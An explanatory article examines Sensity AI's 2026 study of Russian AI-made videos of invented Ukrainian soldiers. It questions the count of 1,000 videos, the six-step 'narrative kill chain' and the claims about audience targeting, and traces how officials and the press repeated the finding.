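# Sensity AI's April 2026 report on Russian synthetic videos about the war in Ukraine

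## What was reported in April 2026, and by whom?

In April 2026 Sensity AI, an Amsterdam company that sells deepfake detection software, published a study of AI-made videos about the war in Ukraine. The company's researchers found more than 1,000 such videos on social media. They described a "narrative kill chain", a sequence of messages that starts with an invented speaker and ends with the acceptance of surrender. Later that month the Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), a Ukrainian state body, cited the study when it said that Russia had turned AI video into a tool of "cognitive warfare" against soldiers, civilians and Western audiences.

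The videos imitate real footage that Ukrainian soldiers film at the front. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale*, an article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien for the broadcaster Euronews, describes one in which a despairing soldier pans the camera along trenches lined with dead and injured men. In another, a soldier criticises the army's leaders and refuses to serve with them. The German broadcaster DW had already looked into a similar clip in *Fact check* (2025). In that clip, an invented young man weeps in the back of a military vehicle, says he is 23 and begs for help because the army is sending him to Chasiv Yar, a town on the eastern front. Ukraine does not conscript men under 25.

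### The terms

A synthetic video is one that an AI model has made or altered, wholly or partly. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person, real or invented, saying or doing something that never happened. An AI-made shot of an empty burning street is therefore synthetic but not a deepfake, though press reports often use the two terms interchangeably. The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the technique behind most current AI, and "fake", according to the Belfer Center's *Tech Policy Factsheet* (2024).

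*Cognitive Warfare is Now Global, Digital, and Persistent*, one of several Sensity AI blog posts drawn from the study, reports both face swaps that combine Russian actors with Ukrainian soldiers and wholly invented soldiers and civilians. Face swaps and text-to-video models are the two main ways to fake a soldier on video. A face swap replaces the face in real footage with another. A text-to-video model generates a clip from a typed description, sometimes with reference images, so the person shown may never have existed. The videos often use synthetic speech to deliver their message.

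The CCD uses slightly different categories. In an earlier statement, covered by the state news agency Ukrinform in *Russia widely using AI in information warfare*, it reserved "deepfake" for recordings with a swapped face or voice and used "partial deepfake" for a real video with an AI-made voice or inserted scenes. By that point in the year, the CCD had counted 191 Russian information operations with AI-generated content, with at least 84.5 million views in total. Operations and videos are different units, so comparing the 191 with Sensity's 1,000 cannot show a trend.

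"Cognitive warfare" is a much looser term than any of these. Here it means efforts to weaken an opponent by changing how its people perceive, reason and decide. Sensity AI describes a continuous, low-intensity assault on people's minds, below the threshold of open war, that erodes trust in institutions, authorities and allies. *Europe's Cognitive Security* (2026) emphasises attention and people's ability to tell signal from noise. On either account, a message does not have to be false to do this. An authentic video of a demoralised soldier, repeated often enough to the right people, could serve the same purpose as a fake one.

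Cognitive warfare has no agreed definition. A July 2026 article in Small Wars Journal (2026) cites Frank Hoffman's survey of the concept, published in the same journal in November 2025, which found that the US military has "no common understanding of Cognitive Warfare". Congress has since directed the Secretary of Defense to define it. There is therefore no agreed test for whether a set of videos counts as cognitive warfare. An official who uses the label is making a judgement about the videos' purpose, which cannot be established by detecting a swapped face.

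### One president, then many soldiers

Deepfakes entered the war on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion, when hackers broke into the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 and uploaded a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky behind a podium. They also inserted it into the channel's live broadcast. According to Taran's *States and disinformation* (2026), the fake Zelensky said he had decided to "return Donbas", the eastern region that Russia was trying to take, and advised everyone to lay down their arms and go back to their families. *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, also describes a call to surrender, but says the fake Zelensky claimed to have resigned and fled Kyiv. It adds that much of the video's reach came from Telegram.

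The deepfake was bad. Zelensky dismissed it as "childish", and Hetzner and Kahn (2022) reported the next day in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* that experts expected later deepfakes to be better.

The video was also weak because everyone in Ukraine knew the man's face and voice, and he could go on camera and deny it. An invented infantryman has no familiar voice to compare with the recording and no press office to issue a denial. He looks like many real, tired soldiers whom viewers don't know. Francesco Cavalli, a founder of Sensity, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, "The old fear was one fake video of a president." Now, Cavalli said, thousands of synthetic videos go out to smaller audiences, and none of them has to go viral to work.

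The older method, making deepfakes of real politicians, is still in use alongside videos of invented soldiers. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two real Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, cited in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

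### Sensity

Sensity was founded in late 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sensity.ai*, and was originally called Deeptrace. Its co-founder and chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, says in Kaptur's *10 questions to a founder* that he previously researched generative models, the kind of AI that makes deepfakes possible, at the University of Amsterdam. The company's first product was a service that scanned videos for malicious alterations, which the Google News Initiative's *Deeptrace (Round 6)* describes as "akin to antivirus software".

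Since its early days, the company has published counts of the deepfakes its software is meant to detect. In September 2019 it announced that 14,000 were circulating online, according to the Google News Initiative's *The public face of deepfake detection*, which also mentions a €50,000 grant. A later count passed 44,000. More than 95% of those were sexual, Patrini said in I amsterdam's *Sensity deepfake detection*, and comedy and politics accounted for most of the rest. In the same interview, Patrini compared the work to an arms race. After people noticed that deepfakes did not blink, ones that did appeared within days. Patrini doubted that anyone would ever solve the problem completely, which would mean continued demand for the company's software.

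Those customers matter when reading the Ukraine study, because one of Sensity's blog posts about it contains both a threat assessment and a sales pitch. Sensity is trying to sell to police forces, forensic laboratories and governments, according to Biometric Update's *Sensity AI gets EIC funding for forensics-focused deepfake detection models*. In 2026 it raised $2.1 million from investors and won €4.9 million in backing from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for technology start-ups. About halfway through the blog post, Sensity begins advising intelligence analysts that older forensic tools are too slow and that software should screen every media file automatically as it arrives. It adds that analysts who worked with it on the investigation reported "dramatic reductions in manual review time".

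The finding may still be right despite Sensity's commercial interest. The company has been collecting deepfakes for years, and a firm that wants its results to stand up in court has good reason to avoid calling real videos fake. The commercial interest is a greater concern for judgments that outsiders cannot easily check, such as which clips belong together and how dangerous the collection is. Sensity distributes the full study through a download form, while the openly available material is limited to blog posts and what journalists and officials have passed on.

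Sensity AI's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* describes its findings as the product of a year's work "alongside the intelligence community inside and outside Ukraine". That probably gave the company's researchers access to material and to people who could interpret it. It also means that Sensity and the Ukrainian authorities, who reached the same conclusion, are not independent sources.

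### The Center for Countering Disinformation

The CCD is a Ukrainian state body. The National Security and Defense Council, which coordinates security policy under the president, decided on 11 March 2021 to create it, almost a year before the full-scale invasion. The centre answers to the Council and may employ up to 52 people, and the president appoints and dismisses its head, according to Kyiv Post's *Zelensky approves regulation on Center for Countering Disinformation*. Its first head told foreign ambassadors in April 2021 that its tasks included countering the "special information operations of the aggressor state", according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The Work of the Center for Countering Disinformation Has Been Presented* (2021).

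The CCD takes part in the information war as well as monitoring it. *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025), the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's official review of the centre's first four years, credits it with identifying 21,335 information threats. It also lists cooperation with all of Ukraine's special services, joint projects with military intelligence, work with Meta, Google and TikTok, and partnerships with European and American bloggers whose audience reaches 10 million subscribers. Andriy Kovalenko ran the centre from January 2024 until September 2026, according to Babel's *The head of the Center for Countering Disinformation Andriy Kovalenko is resigning*. In his farewell message, which the news agency UNN quoted in *Зеленский уволил руководителя ЦПД при СНБО Андрея Коваленко*, he credited the team with building up media output both to counter disinformation and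 to shape a Ukrainian agenda.

The centre's judgements have drawn criticism before. In July 2022 it published a list of public figures whose statements it considered consistent with Russian propaganda. Several of the American commentators and academics on the list rejected the charge, and the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, called the list a departure from democratic values. The CCD removed the list and later published a revised one.

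What the CCD says about Russian videos is still worth considering, because its staff watch Russian channels every day and have partners in the army and the intelligence services. But a wartime government gains from portraying the enemy's propaganda as large, unified and centrally run, and people new to the subject are least able to verify those features.

### How the finding travelled

The study's full title is *The Role of Deepfakes in Cognitive Warfare: A Case Study from the Ukraine Battlefront*. Longterm Wiki's *Sensity AI (Deepfake Detection Research)* has a copy of Sensity's list of reports from 20 March 2026, when the top entry was still a guide to forensic analysis. The company's website listed the study by 9 April. Euronews published its article on 22 April, with examples of the videos and the comments from Cavalli.

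The CCD then posted its summary on Telegram. Ukrinform dates its story about the post to 24 April, but the announcement must be at least a day older, because Rosalie's newsletter *April 23, 2026* (2026) already cites Ukrainian officials as describing a "modular disinformation system" aimed at soldiers, civilians and Western audiences. The same phrase appears in Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says*, so that article was probably also out by 23 April. On 6 May, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, brought the finding to American national-security readers.

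The claim changed as others repeated it. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien wrote of more than 1,000 "similar videos" and a core dataset of 60, but in the CCD's version all 1,000 belong to the kill chain. According to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, the CCD also said Russia's ultimate goal was to create so much confusion that people can dismiss any real evidence, including evidence of crimes, as AI-made. Kyiv Post attributed the same statement to unnamed "analysts", which makes it sound like a separate expert opinion. Rosalie wrote that Ukrainian officials and Sensity had identified the videos together, although the CCD had only cited the company's research.

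The versions differ most on coordination. Kyiv Post relayed the officials' description of a "coordinated psychological warfare campaign". A writer in The Cipher Brief, who used to study adversaries' capabilities and intentions and was arguing for a new US institution against foreign synthetic media, went further and described a "production system" with three "assembly lines". Sensity AI states that the spread of such videos is "not primarily driven by centralized coordination" and depends mainly on how the platforms' algorithms reward emotional content. These positions are compatible if one group makes the videos and the platforms' algorithms spread them. But someone who read only the later versions would think the operation more centralized than Sensity's own words support.

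All of these publications are based on a single investigation by Sensity. Euronews showed examples but relied on Sensity to judge them fake, and the Ukrainian and American pieces added no videos of their own. DW's report on the weeping conscript and the CCD's earlier count are separate evidence that AI-made videos of this kind circulate. Sensity is the only source for the figure of 1,000 and for the pattern that supposedly connects the videos.

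## What does the figure of 1,000 videos count?

The Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien referred to "similar videos", which the CCD's summary called "synthetic videos". The article described the core dataset of 60 videos as "manipulated by artificial intelligence". Ukrinform and Kyiv Post both omitted the number 60 from their accounts of the CCD's post.

The Cipher Brief's description of assembly lines goes further, since it implies that somebody had sorted all thousand videos by audience. The writer also called the videos "AI-generated", which suggests that a model made each clip from scratch, although Sensity's examples include face swaps. By contrast, according to a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, a Ukrainian outlet reported dozens of fakes among more than 1,000 videos. A summary of a news story about a study is weak evidence, but it shows that people understood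 the numbers in more than one way.

The word "similar" is ambiguous. In the Euronews article, it follows the descriptions of the trench video and the soldier who criticises his leaders. A video could be similar to these because it is also fake, or because it also shows a miserable soldier at the front.

### Are all 1,000 synthetic?

On one reading, Sensity found more than 1,000 synthetic videos and chose 60 of them for close study. On the other, it found more than 1,000 videos that looked and sounded alike, and confirmed AI manipulation in 60 of them.

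Ukrainian soldiers do film themselves at the front, and some of them probably complain about their officers. If Sensity confirmed only 60 fakes, as many as 940 of the 1,000 videos could be real. Anyone who called the whole collection synthetic could then be dismissing authentic testimony as AI-made, which is what the CCD accuses Russia of trying to bring about.

It is reasonable to think that all 1,000 videos are synthetic. Researchers usually use "core dataset" for the part of a larger collection that they studied most closely, and the rest of the collection is usually the same kind of material. Cavalli's remark to Euronews about "thousands of synthetic videos" also supports this reading, though he was contrasting a new threat with an old one, not reporting a count. The CCD may also have seen the full study before summarising it.

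However, the Euronews reporters applied the words "manipulated by artificial intelligence" to only 60 of the videos, which would be odd if Sensity had confirmed manipulation in all 1,000. Sensity has also publicised its deepfake counts since 2019, yet its post on the three target audiences contains neither figure, and its post on cognitive warfare refers only to "observed examples". A count of 1,000 confirmed fakes would have been good advertising, though the company may be keeping its numbers for people who fill in the download form.

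It seems somewhat more likely that the figure counts only synthetic videos, mainly because of the phrase "core dataset". But Sensity's blog posts and the press accounts do not settle the question, and the full study is available only through the form. It is clear only that Sensity judged 60 videos to be AI-manipulated. For the rest, "more than 1,000 similar videos" is the safest wording and the closest to the company's own.

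### What could 60 videos show about 1,000?

Sixty videos are enough to support a claim about a thousand if Sensity chose the sixty properly.

Even if the researchers had drawn the 60 videos at random, examined each one and found them all synthetic, the collection could still contain some authentic videos. If a share *p* of the collection were authentic, the probability of drawing 60 synthetic videos would be about (1 − *p*)^60. That result would be very unlikely if 10% of the collection were authentic (about 0.2%), but unsurprising if 1% were (about 55%).

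The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of finding no authentic videos in the sample drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 4.9%. When a random sample contains no exceptions, the "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the sample size. Here that gives 3/60, or 5%, which is about 50 authentic videos in a collection of 1,000. (The exact bound is 47 if the collection holds exactly 1,000 videos and no video is drawn twice.) With a random sample, the CCD could fairly have said that nearly all of the videos were synthetic.

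The word "core" suggests that the 60 videos were not a random sample. Researchers pick a core dataset, perhaps because it has the clearest fakes or the best examples of a message. If Sensity picked these 60 because they were synthetic, the calculation doesn't apply. Any number of the other 940 could be real, so the authentic share of the collection could be anything from zero to 94%.

Sensity could easily fix this by drawing another 60 videos at random from the rest, examining them as carefully as the first 60, and publishing how many turned out to be real. If a sample of 300 contained no real videos, the upper bound on the share of real ones would fall to about 1%. These calculations assume that the examination makes no mistakes, which is optimistic for any detector.

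The same uncertainty affects Sensity AI's claim that a matrix of messages and audiences is empirical proof that the types of video are "not randomly distributed" among soldiers, Ukrainian civilians and Westerners. The post does not give the number of videos used for the matrix. If the matrix uses the core dataset, it has an average of 20 videos per audience. Even if those 20 were a random sample, a theme found in half of them could plausibly appear in anywhere from about 28% to 72% of all videos aimed at that audience. Modest differences between audiences would then be very weak evidence of a real pattern, though they would be much more convincing with 1,000 properly classified videos.

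### What is missing from the count

To judge the figure, a reader would need to know what period it covers, which platforms Sensity searched, which search terms it used, how it treated reposts, what threshold it set for calling a video synthetic, and where to find the data. Sensity's open posts describe the period only vaguely and give none of the other details. Euronews gives a little information about the platforms.

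The company writes that its findings come from work "over the past year", but the videos themselves may be older. A thousand videos would be about 20 a week over one year, or about five a week over the four years since the full-scale invasion.

Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien name TikTok, Telegram, X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as the platforms through which the videos spread, but Sensity may have searched more or fewer platforms than these six.

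The search terms could matter a great deal, because someone who searches for Ukrainian soldiers crying, surrendering or cursing their generals will find videos with similar messages whether or not they share a source. That similarity is a large part of Sensity's argument that the videos belong together, so it matters how much of it came from the search. Videos found by starting from particular accounts or recurring faces would be better evidence of a common source.

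Reposts are probably the biggest problem. DW examined the weeping 23-year-old in 2025, and in November 2026 the Bulgarian fact-checkers at Factcheck.bg were still dealing with a clip of a crying soldier who gives the same age. They traced it to a TikTok account that had spread it in 2025 and no longer exists. Two months earlier, a fake crying soldier had resurfaced on Facebook inside a longer montage, according to Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026). Both cases came after Sensity's study and so are not part of its count, but they show what anyone counting such videos has to decide, namely whether a clip that people upload in three different years is one video or three, and whether a montage counts once or once for every fake in it.

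Variants make the figure even harder to interpret. DW found a single TikTok account with dozens of nearly identical clips, most of which had only a few thousand views, and Sensity AI stresses that propagandists can repackage, translate and revoice the same deepfake repeatedly. The two numbers could therefore also mean 60 distinct fakes and more than 1,000 versions of them, or about 17 versions of each original. This reading would fit the phrase "similar videos" fairly well. All 1,000 videos would then be synthetic, but there would be far less new material than the headline suggests. Nothing Sensity has openly published confirms this or rules it out.

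The count may also depend on the threshold for calling a video synthetic. Sensity's software estimates the probability that a video is AI-generated. When the fact-checkers at VoxCheck ran it on a clip of a supposed soldier's wife, it gave a probability of 99%, according to the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media. A video that scores 60% would be counted with a cut-off of 50% but not with one of 95%. A collection of a thousand videos may include many with scores like that, so the two cut-offs could produce quite different totals.

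If Sensity released its data, outsiders could remove the duplicates and run their own checks, which would answer most of these questions. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report in the video version of their story that the accounts that first post the clips later disappear, so Sensity would have to share saved copies and not only links.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, gave clearer figures in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), which separates suspected videos from confirmed ones. It counts 8 suspected videos in June, 13 in July and 14 in August, and states that detection software confirmed at least 10 with high confidence.

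### Is 1,000 a lot?

Other counts make a total of 1,000 synthetic videos easy to believe. Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua analysed 595 AI-made TikTok videos that used the images of famous women, including 100 that used the same television presenter, according to dev.ua's *Journalists found 595 AI videos spreading panic and fake news on TikTok*. Those 595 videos equal more than half of Sensity's figure, and they come from one genre on one platform. In July 2026, the Polish public broadcaster Polskie Radio reported that the fact-checkers at Konkret24 had found a YouTube channel with more than 50 clips of invented Polish soldiers. In November 2025 alone, the news agency AFP counted dozens of fake Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025). One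 might even expect a search of six platforms over a year to find more than 1,000.

Some investigators count far fewer videos and look at each one more closely. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* describes three viral videos from early May 2026 that the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske documented. Others measure views, as in DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), which reports that a network of AI-made YouTube channels about the war collected close to two billion.

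| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensity, via Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien | "Similar" videos, and a core dataset of manipulated ones | More than 1,000, and 60 |
| CCD, in its earlier statement | Russian information operations with AI-generated content | 191 operations, at least 84.5 million views |
| Texty.org.ua, via dev.ua | AI videos with images of famous women | 595 videos, over 24 million views |
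| Institute for the Study of War | Suspected AI videos of Russian advances, June to August 2026 | 35 videos, at least 10 confirmed |
| Konkret24, via Polskie Radio | Fake Polish soldiers on one YouTube channel | More than 50 clips, the top one with nearly 300,000 views |
| Hromadske, via Euromaidan Press | Viral AI videos aimed at Ukrainians, early May 2026 | 3 videos, one with 900,000 views |
| DFRLab | A network of AI-made YouTube channels about the war | Nearly 2 billion views |
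| The Cipher Brief | Iranian synthetic videos for Western audiences, spring 2026 | More than 110 videos |

These numbers cannot be ranked against each other because their units differ. The number of videos is also a poor guide to the size of the audience. Texty's 595 videos averaged about 40,000 views each. If Sensity's 1,000 were mostly like the clips on the TikTok account that DW found, with perhaps 3,000 views each, they would have about 3 million views in total, an eighth as many as Texty's. Neither Sensity's posts nor the Euronews article gives a view count for the collection.

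A count of synthetic videos also doesn't measure how many of them belong to one campaign. The CCD placed all 1,000 in a Russian system, but people also make videos of weeping soldiers for money. PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly post AI-made videos of American service members, many of them in tears, and explained that creators can earn money from the platforms when such clips go viral. The accounts had more than 174,000 followers between them. The YouTube network DFRLab described was coordinated, and it was also profiting from public interest in the war. People with the same motive could have made some of the videos of fake Ukrainian soldiers in Sensity's collection. Even if all 1,000 videos are synthetic, then, some of them might not be Russian propaganda.

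## What is the "narrative kill chain"?

In its post on the three target audiences, Sensity AI names six steps in the kill chain: manufactured identity, emotional grievance, command delegitimization, situational hopelessness, normalization of surrender or compliance, and cynical meaning destruction.

The post neither numbers nor defines the steps. The order here follows the way Sensity mentions them for each audience, and Sensity calls the last two "later stages". The authoritative list is in the full study and may be longer. "Symbolic victory narratives", which Sensity mentions once in connection with Western viewers, could be a seventh step or just a type of video.

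### The six steps

Manufactured identity means inventing the speaker. The clips look like spontaneous testimony from a soldier or civilian, often in Ukrainian or a dialect, and contain few checkable facts. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, calls these characters "no-names" because they have no name, position or unit, according to Euromaidan Press. One clip that Hromadske documented in May 2026 features a fake rabbi. The technique does not require AI. DFRLab describes a video in which supposed Ukrainian soldiers fire at a woman and child. Investigators found that actors in Ukrainian uniforms had filmed it in Russian-occupied territory.

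The emotional grievance is what the speaker is upset about. In a clip posted on Facebook on 7 May 2026, an invented soldier says he has not been home for two years. Sensity found that videos aimed at civilians also use fear for children and the suffering of ordinary people.

Command delegitimization blames whoever is in charge for the distress. The soldier in the Facebook clip asks whether his sacrifice is necessary if "they", evidently Ukraine's politicians, are building a third house on the French Riviera. In other videos, officers insult recruits, lie about supplies or admit to sending men to the front as cannon fodder. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien include a face-swapped clip of soldiers who say they have heard nothing from their command.

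Videos at the situational hopelessness step convey that things will not get better. Those for troops show encirclements, terrible losses and collapsing lines that are exaggerated or made up. In a TikTok clip from 30 April 2026, an invented soldier says that Zelensky will not stop the war until no one is left in the trenches, the villages or the cities. Videos for civilians have a more political message, that nothing improves and the state does not listen.

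Normalization of surrender or compliance presents giving up or complying as a way out. Sensity describes "guided surrender videos" that portray giving up as rational, humane and approved by outsiders.

Cynical meaning destruction is the hardest step to define because the post gives no example of it. Sensity says only that propagandists use it sparingly on Ukrainian civilians, since open nihilism could backfire. The message is presumably that everything the viewer is fighting for is meaningless.

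Five of the six steps are messages. The other, manufactured identity, is a way of making a video, and any deepfake of an invented soldier uses it, whatever the soldier says. Sensity lists this step among those emphasized for civilians and Westerners but not for troops, which is odd if all three groups are watching invented people.

### One soldier's testimony

The video of the weeping 23-year-old on his way to Chasiv Yar is a good test of the scheme, although Sensity has not said publicly whether its collection includes it. "I don't wanna die," he says in the version quoted in Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers*.

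His identity is manufactured. The CCD said that the face belongs to a Russian citizen, but gave no details. His tears, age and fear of death convey the grievance. He does not attack his commanders, but a viewer who knows that he is too young for conscription could conclude that the army is breaking the law. He conveys hopelessness by talking about Chasiv Yar as a death sentence. He does not surrender or advise anyone else to, and he is not cynical, since he badly wants to live.

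So a few seconds of video contain four of the steps, one of them only by implication, and the viewer takes them in all at once. Another clip, from February 2026, combines much the same steps. ArmyInform's *A unit in a swamp, a soldier without a name* (2026) describes a nameless AI-made soldier who complains about bad commanders and an abandoned unit. The Ukrainian military outlet called the clip a new episode of an old plot. In practice, the steps seem to be combined within a clip rather than carried out in order.

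### Three audiences

Sensity thinks the videos combine these elements differently for Ukrainian troops, the Ukrainian public and diaspora, and Western opinion. The table compares Sensity's account with the CCD's summary, as reported by Ukrinform.

| Audience | Steps stressed, according to Sensity | Intended result, according to Sensity | Themes in the CCD's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian troops | Emotional grievance, command delegitimization, situational hopelessness, normalization of surrender or compliance | Lasting mental fatigue and doubt, which weaken performance in combat | Futility of resistance, collapse of the front, distrust of military leaders |
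| Ukrainian public and diaspora | Manufactured identity, emotional grievance, command delegitimization. Hopelessness builds up over time, and the last two steps are rare | Less trust in the state and army, less civic participation, less tolerance for long mobilization | Emotional fatigue, acceptance of Russian conditions, distrust of institutions |
| Western public | Manufactured identity, emotional grievance, situational hopelessness, with some command delegitimization | Weaker agreement on military, financial and political support for Ukraine | Demonization of Ukraine, hostility to Ukrainian refugees, doubts about the value of support |

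The intended results are modest, and Sensity does not believe that the videos' makers expect a mutiny in the army or a revolt at home. A soldier who doubts his officers may hesitate, which is enough for the makers' purposes. A voter in Germany who comes to see the war as lost can stop supporting Ukraine and consider that prudent rather than a betrayal.

The CCD's version mentions refugees, but Sensity's post does not. Kyiv Post also reports that theme, so it was almost certainly in the CCD's announcement. The CCD may have taken it from the full study or from its own monitoring. The theme is familiar from other campaigns. LBC's *Russia weaponising AI deepfakes in grey zone warfare to shatter western support* covers another report, which describes campaigns in Poland and Germany that portray Ukrainian refugees as criminals or economic burdens, partly through invented stories of violence and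 welfare abuse.

The other difference is the audience for one step of the scheme. The CCD says the videos encourage civilians to accept Russian conditions, while Sensity says the makers rarely use surrender or compliance on civilians and mostly keep it for soldiers. Unless the full study differs from the blog post, the CCD has moved that step from soldiers to civilians. The Cipher Brief then repeated the CCD's version and added that each group of videos was "engineered to produce predictable cognitive effects".

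### Where the term comes from

A kill chain was originally a military procedure for attacking a target. US doctrine divides it into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" a target means to establish its location. The procedure is called a chain because a failure at any stage stops the attack. For example, if an aircrew finds a missile launcher and then loses track of it, the crew cannot hit it.

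Three researchers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to hackers. They divided an intrusion into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target.
2. Weaponization: the intruder hides malicious code in something harmless, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, often by email.
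4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by means of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code sets up a back door.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruder's server.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what he came for, typically stealing data.

Each phase depends on the ones before it, so an intruder can't use an email to install a back door if the email never arrives. The researchers concluded that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, and that intruders who reuse their tools give defenders extra chances to stop them. In their example, an intruder comes back in March with a new delivery method that gets past the old defences. The attempt fails because the intruder reuses a software exploit that the defenders discovered in December.

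Others then adapted the model to propaganda. In 2019, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an influence operations kill chain. One of its steps is to "find the cracks in the fabric of society". Hutchins later moved to Meta and co-wrote a version for all kinds of online abuse, from espionage to fraud. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes ten links, from acquiring and disguising accounts and other assets to trying to survive a takedown.

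Nimmo and Hutchins claim less for this version. Breaking one link can disrupt "at least part of the operation", but stopping all of it may require breaking many. They also call the links modular, because not every operation uses all ten. They leave out anything investigators can only guess at, such as an operation's strategic goal.

Blackbird.AI, which sells software for tracking hostile narratives, combined kill chains with narratives before Sensity did. It had a seven-stage model in 2021, according to Patterson's *Narrative Kill Chain*, an article about a company webinar of that name. Blackbird.AI later replaced the stages with a catalogue of tactics, such as impersonating authorities and posting the same material on several platforms. Its chief executive, Wasim Khaled, explained that ordinary cyberattacks go through their targets in sequence, while information attacks run on many platforms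 at the same time.

### Does breaking one link stop the attack?

Unlike the Lockheed Martin and Meta chains, which list attackers' actions, Sensity's chain mostly lists messages in the videos. This matters because a message can work without the one before it. For example, a soldier can lose hope about the front without first losing faith in his officers.

If platforms removed every fake video of an officer insulting recruits, the fake videos of trenches full of bodies would be just as frightening. Sensity's own account also suggests that the steps don't depend on one another. Civilians rarely get the last two steps, and the post mentions neither of them for Western viewers, yet Sensity regards the videos for both groups as strategic weapons. It also writes that the intended outcomes require only repetition, plausibility and psychological fatigue, none of which requires the steps to come in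 a particular order.

Manufactured identity is the most promising link to break, because viewers who know that the soldier does not exist also know that his two years away from home are invented. But Sensity maintains that the videos can wear soldiers down "without requiring belief in the content's factual accuracy". In that case, exposing the speaker would not be enough, though debunking should work better if Sensity is wrong. Either way, propagandists can also use authentic videos, which need no invented identity.

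A defender would do better to look for the kinds of links on Meta's list. The clip in ArmyInform's article came from a new TikTok account with no history, which somebody had to set up before posting. Nimmo and Hutchins describe a hypothetical operation whose fake accounts share an unusual email provider and AI-made profile pictures. A platform that searched for this combination might catch more accounts before they posted anything, whether their videos were about corrupt officers or hopeless trenches.

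The CCD called the system "modular", which is a better description than "chain". A modular system keeps working when someone takes out a part.

### Does the matrix show targeting?

Sensity AI says its Operational Emphasis Matrix, a table of messages and audiences, "empirically demonstrates" that different targets get different steps and that the narratives adapt to each group's psychological vulnerabilities. The matrix may rest on few videos, but a more serious problem is that Sensity does not explain in the post how it decided whether a video was aimed at troops, civilians or Westerners.

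The post describes only the content of the three groups of videos, not who followed the accounts, which hashtags they used or where the viewers lived. If the analysts put a video under "troops" because it showed a collapsing front, the matrix would inevitably show that videos for troops are about collapsing fronts, even if one person had uploaded all of the videos to one account for anyone to watch.

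A video's content can be a poor guide to its intended audience. Sensity lists supposed underage recruits among the themes for Western viewers, which suggests that the video of the weeping 23-year-old was aimed at the West. But the Kyiv Independent reported that most videos in the same campaign were in Ukrainian, with Russian and English versions for wider circulation. The experts it quoted thought the campaign was meant for audiences in Ukraine and abroad.

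The fake rabbi is even harder to match to an audience. He says that draft dodgers should lose their citizenship and that Ukraine belongs to "us, real Ukrainians". Euromaidan Press points out that Ukrainians could take this as proof of Jewish arrogance, while Russians could take the video as proof of Ukrainian antisemitism. Russians are not among Sensity's three audiences.

The target audiences also do not include Russian generals. In the summer of 2026, Russian sources began posting AI-altered videos of troops raising flags in places that Russia had not captured. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that some Russian units may have published them to convince their own leadership that they had met its deadlines. An analyst sorting by content might well file these videos under "collapse of the front", a narrative aimed at Ukrainian soldiers.

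Nimmo and Hutchins use a stricter test for targeting, based on what operators do to reach people. Buying adverts counts, and so does choosing hashtags that a particular group follows. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copied the websites of European news outlets, blocked visitors from outside the countries it was interested in, which is good evidence of an intended audience. When an operation uploads its material and makes no visible effort to reach anyone, they call it "post and pray". Some of the Ukrainian videos may pass the stricter test, but Sensity's description of its matrix does not include it.

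Sensity AI undercuts its own claim in its post on cognitive warfare, where it writes that the platforms' algorithms let narratives "self-segment across adjacent audiences". The platforms may therefore partly determine who watches a video after it is uploaded, whatever audience the maker had in mind.

There is even less support for a planned sequence. NewsGuard sees many separate narratives, including mass surrenders, underage recruits and corrupt officials who cut off people's electricity. *Weinende Soldaten, angebliche Desertion*, an article by the German-Austrian fact-checking network GADMO, reports that these narratives often follow the news closely, for example during the fighting for Pokrovsk. Propagandists who react to the week's headlines would, over a year, produce videos that fit most of Sensity's steps without planning a chain.

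Sensity could fairly answer that chance is a poor explanation for consistent differences between the groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that 12 of 20 videos for troops encouraged surrender but only 2 of 20 for civilians did. If the message were unrelated to the audience, a gap at least that large would occur only about 0.2% of the time. There is also little doubt about whom some videos are for. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign* (2026) describes fake Polish soldiers who criticise Ukraine, the EU and the Polish government. Such videos are very unlikely to be meant to demoralise Ukrainian soldiers. In 2024, DFRLab had already noted that recent AI-altered videos were aimed at narrow groups, probably because earlier ones had failed to fool a broad public.

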